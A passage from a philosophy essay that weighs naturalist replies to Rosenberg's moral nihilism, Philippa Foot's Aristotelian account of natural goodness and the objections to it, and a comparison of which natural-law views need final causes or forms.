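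When Rosenberg says that racist norms would not be right even if they were useful, he seems to be relying on a moral judgement. He can legitimately reply that he is only borrowing it from his opponents, who would not accept racism on those terms. His step about selection and truth is weaker. Selection did not specifically favour true beliefs about arithmetic either, yet people can check their sums because it gave them a general ability to reason. If people can also reason about how to treat one another, and have sometimes corrected their inherited prejudices in this way, a partial match between morality and usefulness need not be a coincidence. Rosenberg would say that there is nothing for such reasoning to get right, but his argument was supposed to prove that.

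Rosenberg and Sommers argued in 2003 that there are no grounds for a belief if the best explanation of why people hold it does not require it to be true. The Secular Frontier's article replies that a belief with a disreputable origin may still have good grounds. Even a belief without grounds may be true. Nobody has grounds for believing that the number of stars is even, but it does not follow that the number is odd. At most, Rosenberg and Sommers's principle would show that we do not know which acts are wrong.

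Many naturalists deny that naturalism leads to nihilism. In the Center for Naturalism's *Is Naturalism Nihilistic?*, Tom Clark agrees with Rosenberg that there are no free-floating moral facts. He thinks that moral norms rest on needs that evolution gave us, such as the need to get along with other people, and that someone who wants to get along should generally behave morally. Richard Carrier, who commented on Rosenberg's essay, says that people derive an ought from an is all the time in surgery and car repair. For example, a surgeon ought to wash her hands because otherwise her patients will get infections.

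Catherine Driscoll, another commentator, explains why this did not satisfy Rosenberg. "Stealing undermines society" gives a reason not to steal only to people who care about society, but we ordinarily think that stealing is wrong for everyone, including those who don't care. Clark answers that morality could have no deeper basis than desires that nearly everybody has, so lacking one is not a defect. Although Clark, unlike Rosenberg, thinks that purposes, beliefs and desires are real, their views of morality are closer than the word "nihilism" suggests. Both deny that any moral facts hold independently of human beings, but they disagree about whether rules that depend on people's needs and desires count as morality. The philosopher Robert Pippin objected, more practically, that people who must decide whether to lie cannot wait for their neurons to decide for them. Rosenberg replied that he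 shares Pippin's opposition to racism and patriarchy, but that nobody can justify it in the way philosophers have tried to since Plato.

### Foot's wolves

The British philosopher Philippa Foot once held a view like the one Driscoll criticises. In a 1972 article she argued that moral rules give reasons only to people who care about the things morality protects. She later changed her mind, and her book *Natural Goodness* (2001) defends a view much closer to Aristotle's.

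Foot begins with what biologists and naturalists say about a species. Owls hunt at night, so an owl that cannot see in the dark is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats its share of the kill but never joins the hunt is defective too. We can say this without asking what the wolf wants, and without supposing that anyone designed it. Foot thinks that moral judgements have the same structure. Human beings live by cooperating, and, as Anscombe had argued, they need some way of getting one another to do things without force. Promising and being able to take people at their word both meet this need. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient is therefore defective as a human being, much as the wolf that never joins the hunt is defective as a wolf, whether or not he cares about other people.

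This also fits cases where nobody is harmed. Foot describes an explorer who promised a servant never to photograph him, and kept his word even when the man was asleep and would never have known. She thinks human beings need people who keep their word in such cases. Daniel failed to do this, although Priya got her application in on time.

One objection to Foot is that natural history includes some ugly facts. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, and by Foot's method a male that spared them might count as defective. Hostility to strangers may also have helped human groups survive. Foot can reply that the human good involves much more than surviving and having children, since she does not think that people who choose to be childless are defective. But then we need to judge which of the things human beings naturally do belong to a good human life, and we cannot do that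 from natural history alone.

John McDowell raised a different difficulty by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. It might agree that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why *it* should hunt when it could let the others do the work. This is close to Hart's point about individuals. Foot replies that reasoning well about what to do includes recognising reasons like these, so it makes no sense to demand a further reason to act on them. Many readers will feel that she has built her conclusion into her idea of reasoning well. Natural lawyers who say that the liar has mistaken his own good face much the same objection.

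### Which views need final causes or forms

| View | Needs final causes? | Needs forms? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional natural law (Oderberg, Feser) | Yes, including ends that nobody intends | Yes |
| O'Brien and Koons on the object of an act | Yes, because behaviour has ends before anyone chooses it | Yes, as they present it |
| New natural law (Grisez, Finnis, Boyle) | Only the ends that people act for | Not to know what is good |
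| Foot | Yes, in the sense that parts and activities of living things are for something | Only a form of life, meaning how a species lives |
| Naturalists such as Clark | Only needs and desires | No |
| Nice nihilism | No | No |

New natural lawyers are harder to classify than the others, because George grounds the basic goods in human nature but thinks people can know them without studying human nature. Foot is also a borderline case. Unlike Millikan, she does not define functions by natural selection, but she does not treat them as a separate kind of cause either, and a reductionist could accept much of what she says about wolves.

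O'Brien and Koons may need forms and final causes less than they claim. Much of their case against Jones depends on what normally happens when someone fires a gun at a person's head, and on what people in a given practice know. A reductionist can accept both, and add that a man who knowingly does what normally kills cannot disown the death. Forms would matter more in the Phoenix case, where the verdict depends on what is natural for an embryo.

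Traditional natural lawyers cannot make their theory more modest by claiming that only human beings have forms. Oderberg rejects this option because he finds it inexplicable that human beings would have a nature when nothing else does. So if his derivation correctly explains why Daniel should not have lied, stones and fish must have essences too.
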